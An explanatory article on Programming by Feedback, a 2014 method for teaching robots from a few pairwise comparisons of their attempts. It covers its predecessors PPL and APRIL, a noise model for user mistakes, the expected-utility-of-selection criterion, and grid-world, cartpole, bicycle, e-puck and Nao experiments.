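# Programming by Feedback: teaching robots from a few pairwise comparisons

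## Teaching a robot by comparing its attempts

Programming by Feedback is a machine learning method in which a person teaches a robot or a program by comparing its attempts at a task. The machine shows two attempts, and the person says which is better. The machine uses a few such answers to estimate what the person wants and looks for a way of acting that fits. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) presented the method in *Programming by Feedback* at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It grew out of two systems that the same French group had built in 2011 and 2012. The wider family of methods is also called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Akrour (2024) notes in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* that its main use today is in training large language models.

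A robot vacuum cleaner's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it senses, such as backing up and turning left when the front bumper touches something. Many robots store this rule as a neural network, a function whose output depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called network weights. One complete cleaning run is a *demonstration*, also called a trajectory. A *reward* is a number attached to each moment of the run, such as one point for each gram of dust and minus ten for a fall down the stairs. *Features* are numbers that describe a whole run, such as the share of time the cleaner spent on open floor, along the walls, or stuck under the sofa. A *utility function* turns the features into a single score. All the systems in this line of work assume it is a weighted sum.

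Suppose the owner's utility function gives open floor a weight of 1, walls 0.5 and being stuck −2. A run that spends 50 per cent of its time on open floor, 20 per cent at walls and 30 per cent stuck scores 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0. A run with a split of 40, 50 and 10 per cent scores 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.45, so the owner prefers it. The owner probably could not state these weights, but answering that the second run was better rules out every set of weights that would score the first run higher, and each further answer can rule out more.

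### Three ways of teaching

Reinforcement learning, the standard approach, searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time, but somebody has to write the reward function. *Learning with the human in the loop* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2015) illustrates the dilemma with a robot that hunts for treasure. If only the treasure carries a reward, the robot wanders with nothing to learn from and is unlikely to find it. Designing a reward that guides the robot along the way takes expertise in both the task and reinforcement learning. Akrour adds that a reward function usually has to trade off conflicting aims, and that a slight change can greatly alter the robot's behaviour, so designers end up tuning it by trial and error.

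Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from a good solution, demonstrated by an expert. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) uses the example of driving, where a competent driver can demonstrate the task but would struggle to specify how to trade off its aims. The method assumes that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features. The algorithm looks for weights under which the expert's demonstration scores higher than every policy found so far, then computes a new policy that does well under those weights. It repeats these steps until the policy performs about as well as the expert. However, the person must be able to do the task in a way that carries over to a robot with a different body and different senses. Akrour also argues that demonstrations suit tasks people already know how to solve and leave the machine little room to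 find a new solution.

In the third way, the robot makes the attempts and the user only compares them. Each comparison gives the robot at most one bit of information, far less than a reward function or a complete demonstration, but the user needs neither mathematics nor any skill at the task. The robot can also certainly do what the user is judging, since it has just done it. Akrour and colleagues ranked the methods by the expertise they require, from most to least: writing rewards, demonstrating a solution, correcting the robot's attempt, and comparing two attempts.

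The group came to comparisons through swarm robotics, which tries to get reliable collective behaviour out of many small and possibly unreliable robots. A designer can say what the swarm should achieve, but nobody knows what each robot should do from moment to moment to achieve it. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag likened this to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony accomplishes a given task. Without a target behaviour for the individual robot, a designer can neither write a reward for it nor demonstrate what it should do, and a person can hardly take the place of one robot in the swarm anyway. They did not expect simulation to help much, because the computation it requires grows faster than the number of robots, and small manufacturing differences between the robots make its predictions inaccurate. But someone watching the swarm can still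 tell a better performance from a worse one.

Later work has narrowed this argument. *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023) applied inverse reinforcement learning to swarms of 20 robots. Users demonstrated only where the robots should end up, not how they should get there. On four simulated missions, the results were about as good as those of two design methods that had the true objective function, but the new method used fifty times as much simulation. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026) let a person steer three robots through a whole run with commands such as "stop", "come" and "leave". A person can therefore demonstrate some swarm behaviours, and the case for comparisons is strongest when the mission depends on more than final positions and nobody can direct the robots by hand.

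### Preference-Based Policy Learning

The 2011 system repeats four steps. The robot demonstrates a policy, the user ranks it against earlier ones, a learning method turns the rankings into a utility function, and the robot uses that function to search for its next policy.

The system first needs features, which Akrour and colleagues built from the robot's own log. They wanted a method that would run without a simulator, so they could not use informative features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. At every time step, the log holds one value for each sensor and each motor. The program compares this list of values with the ones it has already stored. If the list differs from every one of them by more than a threshold ε in at least one entry, the program stores it as the centre of a new cluster. A demonstration then becomes a histogram of the fraction of time steps the robot spent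 in each cluster. One cluster might correspond to a wall close on the left while the robot turns right, but nobody has to know what it means. When a later run produces a new cluster, the earlier runs get a zero for it. A smaller ε gives a finer description but steeply increases the number of clusters. With the setting used in the experiments, there were fewer than 1,000.

A ranking support vector machine, a standard method for learning an order from examples, then finds the weights of the utility function. Let μᵢ be the histogram of a demonstration that the user prefers to another with histogram μⱼ. The method looks for a weight vector w such that, for every pair of this kind,

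⟨w, μᵢ⟩ − ⟨w, μⱼ⟩ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ, with ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0,

and it picks the w that minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ. The angle brackets stand for the weighted sum of features. Each preferred demonstration should therefore score at least one point more than its rival. The slack ξᵢⱼ measures how far a pair falls short of that, and the constant C sets the penalty for falling short. The first term keeps the weights small, so that the method does not satisfy the constraints with extreme values.

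To generate new policies, the program runs an evolutionary search. It takes the current best policy, makes seven randomly altered versions of its network, runs each one, computes their histograms and carries the best one forward. In the maze experiment, the program did ten rounds of this before each demonstration, so the robot tried about 70 policies on its own for every one that the user saw. Clusters that no demonstration has visited yet have a weight of zero, so estimated utility alone would not reward the search for exploring them. The program therefore adds a bonus for runs that visit different clusters from those of earlier demonstrations, and it raises or lowers the bonus according to how often new policies succeed.

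The group did use a simulator for the tests, a public one so that others could reproduce the results. In the main experiment, a robot had to cross a maze and reach a green zone within 2,000 time steps; following a known route would take about 1,000. The robot had eight infrared sensors with a range of six centimetres, so it could not distinguish between places farther than that from any wall. A neural network with 121 weights turned the sensor readings into two motor commands. As a baseline, the group used preferences to guide the evolutionary search directly, without a learned utility function. Averaged over 41 runs, Preference-Based Policy Learning reached the green zone after 39 demonstrations and the direct search after 140. Preference-Based Policy Learning needed fewer because its utility function discards unpromising policies before the user has to watch them.

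The saving was larger, about tenfold, in a second experiment where two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together. There was no saving in a toy problem on a four-by-four grid. Novelty search, which ignores the goal and only seeks unfamiliar behaviour, found an optimal policy there after about 20 demonstrations, while learning the user's preferences took about 30. In the maze, novelty search did worse than even the direct search. Learning what the user wants seems to help when there are too many possible policies for seeking variety alone to work.

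One variant in the maze experiment learned the utility function on the 121 network weights instead of on the histogram, which describes the behaviour the user judges. It brought no gain over the direct search. In a weighted sum over network weights, strengthening a given connection either always raises the robot's score or always lowers it, but its effect on a real network is not so consistent. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) pointed out in *APRIL* that a small change in the weights can make a robot turn left instead of right in front of an obstacle, after which the whole run may go differently. The user may therefore judge the runs of two nearly identical networks quite differently, and a few dozen rankings are far too few to learn such an irregular relation.

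The group's later systems keep this split between a policy's parameters, which the machine needs to run and vary the policy, and the features of its behaviour, which the machine needs to score it. The drawback is that running a network produces a histogram, but there is no practical way to work backwards from a desirable histogram to a network that would produce it.

### APRIL

APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning) followed in 2012 and changed how the machine chooses what to show next. It replaced the bonus for unfamiliar behaviour, which was a rule of thumb, with an estimate of how useful a comparison would be.

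Akrour and colleagues considered every utility function that agrees with the user's answers so far, rather than only the best-fitting one. A candidate demonstration splits this set into functions that rate it above the best earlier demonstration and functions that rate it below. The user will pick the candidate if their true utility function is in the first group, and will otherwise keep the earlier demonstration. The *expected utility of selection* is the utility of whichever demonstration the user would pick, averaged over the set. A candidate can score well because it is probably good, or because it would be excellent under a fair share of the remaining utility functions. Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier had developed the criterion for recommender systems in 2010.

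An exact average over so many dimensions would take too long to compute, so APRIL uses two shortcuts. First, it runs the ranking method twice, once assuming the user prefers the candidate and once assuming the opposite, and uses each resulting weight vector to represent its part of the set. Second, it estimates the probability of each part from how easily the ranking method could satisfy the constraints there. In an artificial test with 10 to 100 dimensions, the shortcuts tracked a much heavier calculation based on 10,000 sampled utility functions, though less closely as the number of dimensions grew.

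The group tried APRIL on two standard problems. In the mountain car problem, an underpowered car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach the top. In the cancer treatment simulation, the policy sets the drug dose over twelve months; a high dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity. Averaged over 101 runs, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons on each problem to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, which took 7 rounds on the mountain car and 2 on the cancer simulation. A general-purpose evolutionary optimiser did not catch up on either problem in the same number of demonstrations.

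The figures 15, 7 and 2 measure different things. Each of APRIL's 15 is an answer from the user. Inverse reinforcement learning started with an expert's solution, which Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, describe as the best trajectory out of 1,000. Its rounds are computation, and no one has to answer further questions. Sebag and colleagues concluded that demonstrating the target behaviour is worth roughly 15 bits of feedback. That is little feedback to need in place of an expert, but the estimate comes from two small problems in which the policy receives only two numbers as input.

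In all of these experiments, the preferences came from a simulated user, not a person. This was a program that applied a known criterion, without the boredom or mistakes that can affect a person's answers. In the maze, it chose the policy that came closer to the green zone or reached it sooner, and counted a small difference as a tie. On the mountain car, it used much the same rule, with the hilltop as the goal. In the cancer simulation, it chose the policy with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of the year.

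Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote to the APRIL paper that real preferences are likely to be noisy, but argued that with so few comparisons and so many features, some utility function would always fit the answers. That function may not be the right one. A single wrong answer removes the user's real utility function from the set that fits the answers, and later correct answers can't restore it. The slack in the ranking method softens contradictions between answers, but the method doesn't estimate how likely the user is to misjudge a given pair. In *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote that APRIL did not account for such noise. They expected errors to be more likely when the user has to watch whole trajectories, and when two attempts are equally bad and the user has no real preference between them. Neither of the first two systems had a model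 of the user's mistakes, and the 2014 paper set out to supply one.

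## How Programming by Feedback works

Programming by Feedback keeps the loop of the earlier systems but allows for wrong answers when it estimates what the user wants. After a first demonstration, the program shows a new one each round, and the user says whether it is better or worse than the best so far. The program uses the answer to update the *posterior*, a probability distribution over the utility functions the user might have, and searches for the policy that would be most useful to show next. When the user stops the loop, the program returns the policy with the highest *expected utility*, its utility averaged over the posterior.

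Akrour and colleagues also considered showing two new demonstrations in each round. They settled on one because the user has already seen the best demonstration so far and therefore has only half as much to watch. Showing one also simplifies the computation, since the program searches for one policy instead of a pair. The drawbacks are that the user has to compare the new demonstration with one they remember, and that the most informative pair may not include the best demonstration so far.

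### Allowing for mistakes

*On-board Robot Interactive Training* reports that when Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tried APRIL on a robot, they could not ignore the noise in the user's preferences. They therefore needed a model of the user's errors. That workshop paper and *Interactive Robot Education* introduced one in 2013, and the 2014 paper adopted it.

The model uses two numbers. The *margin* z is the true utility of the first demonstration minus that of the second. The threshold δ is the margin above which the user never makes a mistake. If z is greater than δ, the user always prefers the first demonstration, and if z is less than −δ, always the second. In between, the user prefers the first with probability

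(δ + z) / 2δ.

With δ = 0.4, for example, two equally good demonstrations each have a 50 per cent chance. If the first is better by 0.1, its chance rises to 62.5 per cent, and if it is better by 0.3, to 87.5 per cent. (On their conference poster, Akrour and colleagues misprinted the formula as (1 + z)/2, which is correct only when δ = 1.)

The program does not know δ. Akrour and colleagues let this threshold vary from one answer to the next, because with one fixed threshold per user, a single unusually large mistake could prevent the program from finding a utility function that fits all the other answers. A varying threshold may slow learning, but it suits users who change their minds and sessions in which several people take turns giving feedback.

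For each answer, the program treats every threshold between 0 and a *noise bound* M as equally likely. To find the probability of a correct answer at a positive margin z, it averages over these thresholds. A share z/M of them lie below z, and with those the user is certain to be right. For the rest, the probability is 1/2 + z/2δ, and integrating this from z to M produces a logarithm. The average comes to

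P(z) = 1/2 + (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/|z|)) for |z| ≤ M.

The same formula holds for negative margins. P(z) is 1/2 when the margin is zero, 1 when it is M or more, and 0 when it is −M or less. With M = 1, the user picks the better demonstration 67 per cent of the time at a margin of 0.1, 80 per cent at 0.25 and 92 per cent at 0.5.

At the start, the program considers all weight vectors of length one equally probable. It needs to fix the length because doubling every weight would double every margin without changing which demonstration the user prefers. After t answers, the posterior is

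p(w) ∝ P(z₁(w)) × P(z₂(w)) × … × P(zₜ(w)),

where zᵢ(w) is the margin by which the weights w favour the demonstration that the user preferred in comparison i. Each answer therefore multiplies the probability of a weight vector by how likely that answer would be if those weights were the user's own.

Suppose there are only two possible utility functions, both equally likely. The first rates a new demonstration 0.25 above the best so far, and the second rates it 0.25 below. The user prefers the new one. If M = 1, the probability of the first function rises to 80 per cent and the second falls to 20. A second answer like this would raise the first to 94 per cent, while the opposite answer would return both to 50 per cent. If M = 0.25, the first answer already makes the first function certain, and an opposite answer would then rule out that function too, leaving none that fits.

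With a large M, the program learns slowly but can recover from mistakes. Unlike in APRIL, a wrong answer only makes the user's real utility function less probable, provided the margin was smaller than M. The model does not cover mistakes made when the difference is obvious, such as when the user loses attention or presses the wrong button. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) also analysed a model with a constant error rate, where mistakes are equally likely on easy and hard comparisons.

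The usual alternatives to this noise model are a bell-shaped (Gaussian) error and the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of a mistake falls smoothly as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Both have a setting for the amount of noise, but Akrour and colleagues argued that M is easier to choose because it has the same units as utility. If the features are shares of time that add up to 1, two demonstrations can differ in utility by at most √2, or about 1.41. They pointed out that setting M to half of this, about 0.71, amounts to assuming that the user never errs when the margin is larger than that.

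The designer still has to choose M, and the program never revises it. Because the model uses a new threshold for each answer, a long series of consistent answers does not raise the program's estimate of how reliable the user is. In the experiments, setting M too high caused the simulated user to make more mistakes. The program also cannot determine whether the user's preferences serve the user's actual goal, since the answers are its only evidence.

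*On-board Robot Interactive Training* also let the user rate two demonstrations as comparable. The program recorded this as two opposite preferences, which favours utility functions that give both demonstrations about the same score. The 2014 version went back to two possible answers, so a user with no real preference has to pick one anyway. More recently, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026) found in *PB²* that existing methods performed substantially worse when the people judging made errors on similar trajectories.

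The program calculates averages over the posterior using a large sample of weight vectors, whereas APRIL used two. In the grid-world experiment of *Interactive Robot Education*, the sample contained 10,000 vectors. After each answer, the program changes how much each vector counts. Once a small part of the sample dominates the average, the program draws a new sample from the more probable region.

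### Choosing what to show

Like APRIL, Programming by Feedback chooses what to show by expected utility of selection. If E stands for the average over the posterior and the user makes no mistakes, the score of two demonstrations y and y′ is

EUS(y, y′) = E[max(⟨w, y⟩, ⟨w, y′⟩)].

Suppose again that there are two equally likely utility functions, and that the program has two candidates to compare with the best demonstration so far.

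| Demonstration | Utility under function 1 | Utility under function 2 | Expected utility | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| Candidate A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Candidate B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The user would prefer A to the best so far under either function, so A scores 0.5. The user would choose B under function 1 and keep the best so far under function 2, so B scores (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. The program shows B, even though its expected utility is lower than A's, because the user can keep the best so far if B turns out to be worse.

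Ideally, the program would maximise *expected posterior utility*, which also takes into account what it could do with the answer. For each possible answer, it would update the posterior and find the demonstration that now has the highest expected utility. It would then average these utilities according to how likely each answer is:

EPU(y, y′) = P(user picks y) × max_u E[⟨w, u⟩ | user picks y] + P(user picks y′) × max_u E[⟨w, u⟩ | user picks y′].

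In the example, comparing B with the best so far reveals which utility function the user has. The program could then return B for function 1 and A for function 2, so the expected posterior utility is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. Akrour describes this criterion as optimal one step ahead, meaning that it maximizes expected utility after one more answer, but not over a whole series of questions.

Expected posterior utility is hard to compute because each maximum in the formula is a search through all possible policies. The program would have to solve two reinforcement learning problems to evaluate one pair. Expected utility of selection needs only the two demonstrations. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, compared computing times on a set of 506 products. An exact search took two weeks with expected posterior utility and two days with expected utility of selection.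 A search that used expected utility of selection and added one product at a time took less than a second.

Viappiani and Boutilier also proved that if the user makes no mistakes, the pair with the highest expected utility of selection also has the highest expected posterior utility. The proof starts from any pair and replaces each demonstration with the one the program would return if the user picked the original. The new pair's expected utility of selection is at least as high as the old pair's expected posterior utility. In the example, this replaces the best so far with A and keeps B. The expected utility of selection for A and B is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7, the same as the original pair's expected posterior utility.

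Programming by Feedback cannot show A and B together, because one side of every comparison has to be the best demonstration so far. This restriction does no harm in the example, since comparing B with the best demonstration so far is just as informative, but it can do harm in other cases. If the user makes no mistakes and the fixed demonstration is the one with the highest expected utility, choosing the best partner for it is guaranteed to achieve at least 75 per cent of the highest possible expected posterior utility. The best demonstration so far does not always have the highest expected utility; in the example, A's is higher. Akrour and colleagues expected it to come close, but left a precise bound for further work.

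### What ignoring mistakes costs

The program allows for the user's mistakes when it updates the posterior, but not when it chooses what to show. The resulting loss is limited. Under a given utility function, mistakes reduce the expected utility of selection by the margin times the probability of a wrong answer, and they are frequent only when the margin is small. The average loss is largest at a margin of about 0.28M, where the user errs about 18 per cent of the time and the loss is about 0.051M, or M/19.6. Since this is the maximum under any single utility function, the average over the posterior cannot exceed it.

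With M = 1, mistakes can therefore lower a candidate's score by at most 0.051. B leads A by 0.15, so B would still come first if the program took mistakes into account. If two candidates' scores differ by less than 0.051, the program might choose the wrong one, but it would lose at most 0.051 in expected utility of selection. Viappiani and Boutilier derived a similar bound for the Bradley–Terry model, where the worst case occurs at the margin where the user errs about 22 per cent of the time.

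The bound applies to the choice of a single question, not to how many questions the user has to answer or how far the final policy may be from the best one. It also takes the posterior as given, so it doesn't account for errors that arise if M is too low or if the features omit something the user cares about.

Later researchers proved a long-run guarantee for the same criterion in a setting where a person compares options directly and there is no robot policy to search for. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) calls the criterion the expected utility of the best option and also limits the loss from noisy answers. In *qEUBO* (2023), Astudillo, Lin and colleagues proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the expected gap between the recommended option and the best one shrinks to zero faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions.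 Their proof does not cover the further approximations that Programming by Feedback needs to find a policy.

### Searching for the next policy

The selection criterion scores demonstrations, but the program has to choose a policy, and one policy can produce different demonstrations if, for example, the robot's wheels sometimes slip. The program therefore averages the features of all the demonstrations a policy might produce and scores that average as if it were a single demonstration. Ideally, it would score each demonstration and then average the scores.

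This score can be lower than the ideal one but never higher. For example, suppose that under a known utility function, a policy's runs are worth 0.9 half the time and 0 the other half, and the best demonstration so far is worth 0.4. The user would keep the better demonstration each time, so the ideal score is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. The program instead uses the value of the average demonstration, 0.45, which doesn't account for the user keeping the earlier demonstration when a run is worth 0.

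Even this simpler score is unsuitable for standard reinforcement learning, which maximises a sum of rewards collected moment by moment. A single utility function fits that form. If the features measure the time spent in each state, the weight of a state can serve as its reward. The expected utility of selection takes the higher of two such sums, and no set of rewards for individual states can reproduce that. Akrour and colleagues therefore split the search into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems:

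1. Draw one utility function at random from the posterior.
2. Find the policy that is best under that function, and calculate its average demonstration.
3. Keep only the utility functions that rate this demonstration above the best so far, and average their weights according to the posterior.
4. Find the policy that is best under the averaged weights, and repeat from step 3 until the score stops rising.

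The score cannot fall from one round to the next. Under the utility functions that step 3 keeps, the new policy is on average at least as good as the previous one. Under the others, the user would have kept the best demonstration so far, and still can.

However, the search may stop at a local optimum, a policy that these steps cannot improve although a better one exists. This can happen even with candidates A and B. If the program draws function 1, the best policy is the one that produces B. B scores above the best so far only under function 1, so the search stays with B and a score of 0.65. If the program draws function 2, the best policy is the one that produces A. A scores above the best so far under both functions, so step 3 averages the two. Under the averaged weights, A is worth 0.5 and B only 0.45, so the search stops at A with a score of 0.5.

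To reduce this risk, the program restarts the search from other randomly drawn utility functions and keeps the highest-scoring policy. In the 2014 experiments, it used ten restarts and reached a local optimum in fewer than ten rounds each time. The program may have to solve dozens of reinforcement learning problems between one question and the next, which is too many to solve by trial and error on a physical robot. Unlike the 2011 system, it therefore needs a simulator or a model of how each action changes the robot's state.

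## What the experiments found, and who gave the feedback

The group tested the method on five tasks in 2013 and 2014: three simulated ones (a grid world, a pole balanced on a cart, and a bicycle), a small wheeled robot, and a humanoid robot. A program gave the feedback in the simulated tasks, and the researchers gave it for the wheeled robot. The main text of the 2014 paper does not identify who gave it for the humanoid. The tasks needed from 2 to about 30 comparisons each.

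### The grid world and the effect of distrust

The grid world has 25 squares. The robot starts in the middle and should go to one corner and stay there. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, but half of its moves fail. A demonstration lasts 300 steps, and its features are the time spent on each square. The simulated user's utility function gives the corner a weight of 1, the squares around it 1/2 or 1/4, and squares farther away less and less, down to about 1/256. The program estimated the effects of its actions from 1,000 random steps.

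The simulated user made mistakes according to the noise model from the 2014 paper, with a noise bound M_E, while the program assumed a bound M_A. Akrour and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for each bound, always with M_A at least as high as M_E, and averaged the results over 21 runs. The robot reached the target behaviour after about 30 comparisons.

The speed of learning depended mainly on M_E, which reflects how reliable the user really was. M_A affected speed less, but the researchers were surprised that the user made more mistakes when it was higher. A user with M_E = 0.25 was wrong more often when the program assumed M_A = 1 than when it assumed 0.25, although the user's code was the same in both cases.

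The difference came from the pairs the user had to compare. A high M_A slows the program's learning. Sebag and colleagues explain that the user then sees more pairs with a small margin, where mistakes are more likely. For a user with M_E = 0.25, the noise formula gives a 12 per cent chance of a mistake at a margin of 0.1, but 36 per cent at a margin of 0.02. Those mistakes slow the learning further, so the next pairs are also hard to tell apart. With a low M_A, the program learns faster, finds better demonstrations and gives the user easier choices. The beginning is the most delicate phase because the first demonstrations are all poor and hard to rank.

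A real person might also get bored or discouraged by a slow learner. Sebag and colleagues stress in their slides that there were "no psychological effects" in these experiments, because the expert was simulated.

According to the same slides, a program that trusts a mildly unreliable user does better early in a run than one that distrusts a more reliable user. Over a whole run, the user's reliability seems to matter more. In the 2013 version of the experiment, Akrour and colleagues found that the program learned faster with M_E = 0.25 and M_A = 1 than with both at 0.5.

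The group never set M_A below M_E, so the experiment does not show that more trust is always better. If M_A is too low, a single mistake can permanently rule out the user's real utility function. The results therefore support matching M_A to the user rather than setting it as low as possible. The group gave similar advice. On their poster, Akrour and colleagues wrote that the computer must trust the expert "to a limited extent", and Sebag and colleagues had concluded in 2013 that a bit of care is helpful, but not too much.

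Akrour and colleagues had less success with an earlier version of the grid world, in which only 75 per cent of 41 runs had reached the target behaviour after 60 comparisons. The simulated user in that version preferred whichever demonstration got to the goal first or, if neither did, came closest to it. It gave no credit for staying at the goal, and the program went on exploring other parts of the grid. The researchers tentatively blamed this criterion and too small a sample of weight vectors. The later version changed both, so its better result is partly due to a simulated user whose preferences were easier to learn from.

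### Two physical robots

The e-puck is a small wheeled robot. In a 2013 experiment with an earlier version of the method, it had to drive up to a second, stationary robot with its lights on, as if to dock with it. The researchers reduced each picture from the e-puck's camera to one of 16 states: 15 combinations of five distances to the lights and three directions, plus one state for nothing in sight. In each state the e-puck could stand still, drive forwards or backwards, or turn left or right. They also gave the program a table of how each action changes the state, so it did not have to learn this.

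After each demonstration of 80 time steps, Akrour and colleagues themselves triggered the robot's front sensors for "better" or its back sensors for "worse", then put the robot back at the start. In all five runs, the robot reached the goal after five comparisons.

In one run, the third answer was wrong. The weight of the state "nothing in sight" rose above all the others, which misdirected the policy, but the program, which assumed a noise bound of 0.5, recovered one comparison later. The researchers also traced a dip in average performance at the sixth comparison to one run in which the expert mistakenly preferred a demonstration that spent much less time at the goal. They do not make clear whether this was the same mistake.

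This is encouraging, but it is a single recovery, and Akrour and colleagues considered the task easy because the robot can get from the start to the goal without losing sight of its target.

The Nao is a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. Its task in the 2014 paper was to reach a given posture, such as a raised hand, within ten actions. It had three possible actions, and the program estimated their effects from 1,000 random steps. Akrour and colleagues report that, averaged over five runs, the robot needed 10 comparisons in a version with 13 states and 24 in a version with 20. (Sebag's slides from 2014 and 2015 give 12 and 25.) The 20-state version was also harder because its shortest route to the target took all ten actions, so one wasted action meant missing the target. The shortest route in the 13-state version took five actions.

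Some evidence suggests that a person judged the Nao's attempts. The group's poster lists the experiment as "training in-situ", and Programming by Feedback concludes that teaching a robot simple behaviours in a matter of minutes is feasible. The graph of the Nao's "true utility" does not show whether the user was a person or a simulation. A simulated user would have a known utility function to plot, but the group drew a similar graph for the e-puck, where people gave the feedback and the researchers could measure the time spent at the goal. Akrour and colleagues also write on the poster that "all experts (and us) made mistakes". This suggests that people outside the group gave feedback at some point, but the group does not say on the poster how many there were or which robot they taught.

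The only human feedback whose source is clear therefore came from the system's designers, who knew what its features were and what kind of answer would help it. Akrour's doctoral research was meant to let "uninitiated users" teach robots new tasks, according to *Riad Akrour*, his profile page at the Intelligent Autonomous Systems group, which he joined afterwards. Akrour and his colleagues published no separate results for such users, and other researchers did not run tests with paid raters until 2017. In 2024, Akrour noted that most studies in the field still relied on simulated users. He found this understandable because it makes experiments reproducible, but added that little is known about how well simulated users match real people.

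### Balancing a pole and a bicycle

In the cartpole task, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. The program described each demonstration by nine features, each measuring how much time the pole spent near a particular combination of angle and speed. It had a model of the pole's motion estimated from 33,000 recorded steps. The simulated user preferred the demonstration that lasted longer, apart from occasional mistakes. Over 48 runs, the program needed an average of only two comparisons to learn the task, whatever the values of M_E and M_A. By then, it had given the highest weight to the feature closest to the upright position.

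The task was probably close to solved at the start. The poster's graph of the average share of time in balance begins at 0.65, which suggests that even the first policies kept the pole up for about two thirds of the demonstration. The task also needed so few answers that there was little chance for mistakes to do harm.

The bicycle task tested whether the method could handle a policy with many parameters. A neural network with 210 weights controlled the torque on the handlebars and the rider's position on the saddle. Most networks either let the bicycle fall within 300 time steps or kept it up for the full 30,000. The program had a complete simulator and searched for the weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser. It took 15 comparisons on average over 21 runs, again with a simulated user.

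Akrour and colleagues describe this as a low-noise setting, although M_E and M_A were both 1, the noisiest value in the grid world. The two may be consistent, because M is in units of utility. The graph of true utility in the grid world runs from 0 to 1, so if the margins are on the same scale, a user with M = 1 can misjudge any pair, however unequal. In a task where utilities vary more widely, the same M affects only the closer pairs.

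However, it is hard to tell how low the noise on the bicycle was. The graph of its true utility runs from −1.2 to 0.2, which is not a much wider range. The graph also doesn't match the text, which defines the utility as 1 minus the squared angle of the bicycle. A bicycle that leans more than 12 degrees has fallen, so this utility would always be close to 1. The researchers say the results get gradually worse as the noise increases, but the graph in the main text shows only the curve for M = 1.

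| Task | Who answered | Runs | Comparisons | Knowledge of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Simulated user | 21 | About 30 | Model from 1,000 random steps |
| E-puck | The researchers | 5 | 5 | Model supplied by the researchers |
| Nao, 13 states | Not stated in the main text | 5 | 10 | Model from 1,000 random steps |
| Nao, 20 states | Not stated in the main text | 5 | 24 | Model from 1,000 random steps |
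| Cartpole | Simulated user | 48 | 2 | Model from 33,000 recorded steps |
| Bicycle | Simulated user | 21 | 15 | Complete simulator |

### The comparison with a rival method

Akrour and colleagues report that Programming by Feedback needed 2 comparisons for the cartpole and 15 for the bicycle. They say the earlier method in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) needed about 15 for the cartpole and 20 for the bicycle.

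Wilson and colleagues kept a probability distribution over policies rather than over utility functions. Their program shows the expert two short clips that start from the same state, and the expert picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. To choose the clips, the program draws pairs of policies from the distribution and looks for a starting state where they behave differently. A slower variant estimates which answer would change the distribution most. In these tests too, a program gave the answers. The researchers had designed a nearly optimal policy by hand, and this program compared both clips with what that policy would have done.

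The cartpole tasks differed. Wilson and colleagues also penalised movement away from the middle of the track, so their policy had to take four quantities into account. Akrour and colleagues used only the pole's angle and angular velocity. On the bicycle, Programming by Feedback had the harder control problem because it used continuous movements, while Wilson and colleagues allowed five fixed actions. Wilson and colleagues also started their clips close to balance, because a bicycle that is already out of control looks much the same under any policy. With these starting states, randomly chosen pairs worked almost as well as carefully selected ones, but on the mountain car it took more than 500 random pairs to match 50 selected ones.

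The two groups also measured success differently. Wilson and colleagues plotted the expected reward of the learned policy against the number of comparisons and did not define a point at which the task was solved. Akrour and colleagues' figure of 15 for the cartpole refers to keeping the pole balanced for more than 1,400 steps. For their own method, they measured the fraction of a 3,000-step demonstration in which the pole was balanced.

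Counting comparisons also leaves out how much the user has to watch. Wilson and colleagues' bicycle clips lasted 300 steps, which they put at a few seconds of riding, so 20 comparisons of two clips each add up to 12,000 steps. A single successful demonstration in Programming by Feedback lasts 30,000 steps, or several minutes. The length makes no difference to a simulated user, but a person might well prefer 20 questions about short clips to 15 about long rides. But short clips require somebody to choose useful starting states, and Akrour and colleagues thought this demanded expertise that their own method doesn't need.

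The figures do not establish that Programming by Feedback needs fewer answers, because the groups did not run both methods on the same task with the same measure. Akrour and colleagues attributed the advantage on the bicycle to learning about behaviour rather than policy parameters, which reduced the number of unknown weights by a factor of five. This explanation is plausible and fits the 2011 maze result, where learning preferences directly on the network's weights brought no gain.

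### Why so few answers were enough

*Machine learning and the expert in the loop* (Sebag, 2014) uses the game of Twenty Questions to illustrate how much a few bits of information can convey, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million words. By the same calculation, 15 comparisons can distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possibilities, and two comparisons only four. Mistakes reduce the information in each answer, so one with an 80 per cent chance of being right carries only about 0.28 bits.

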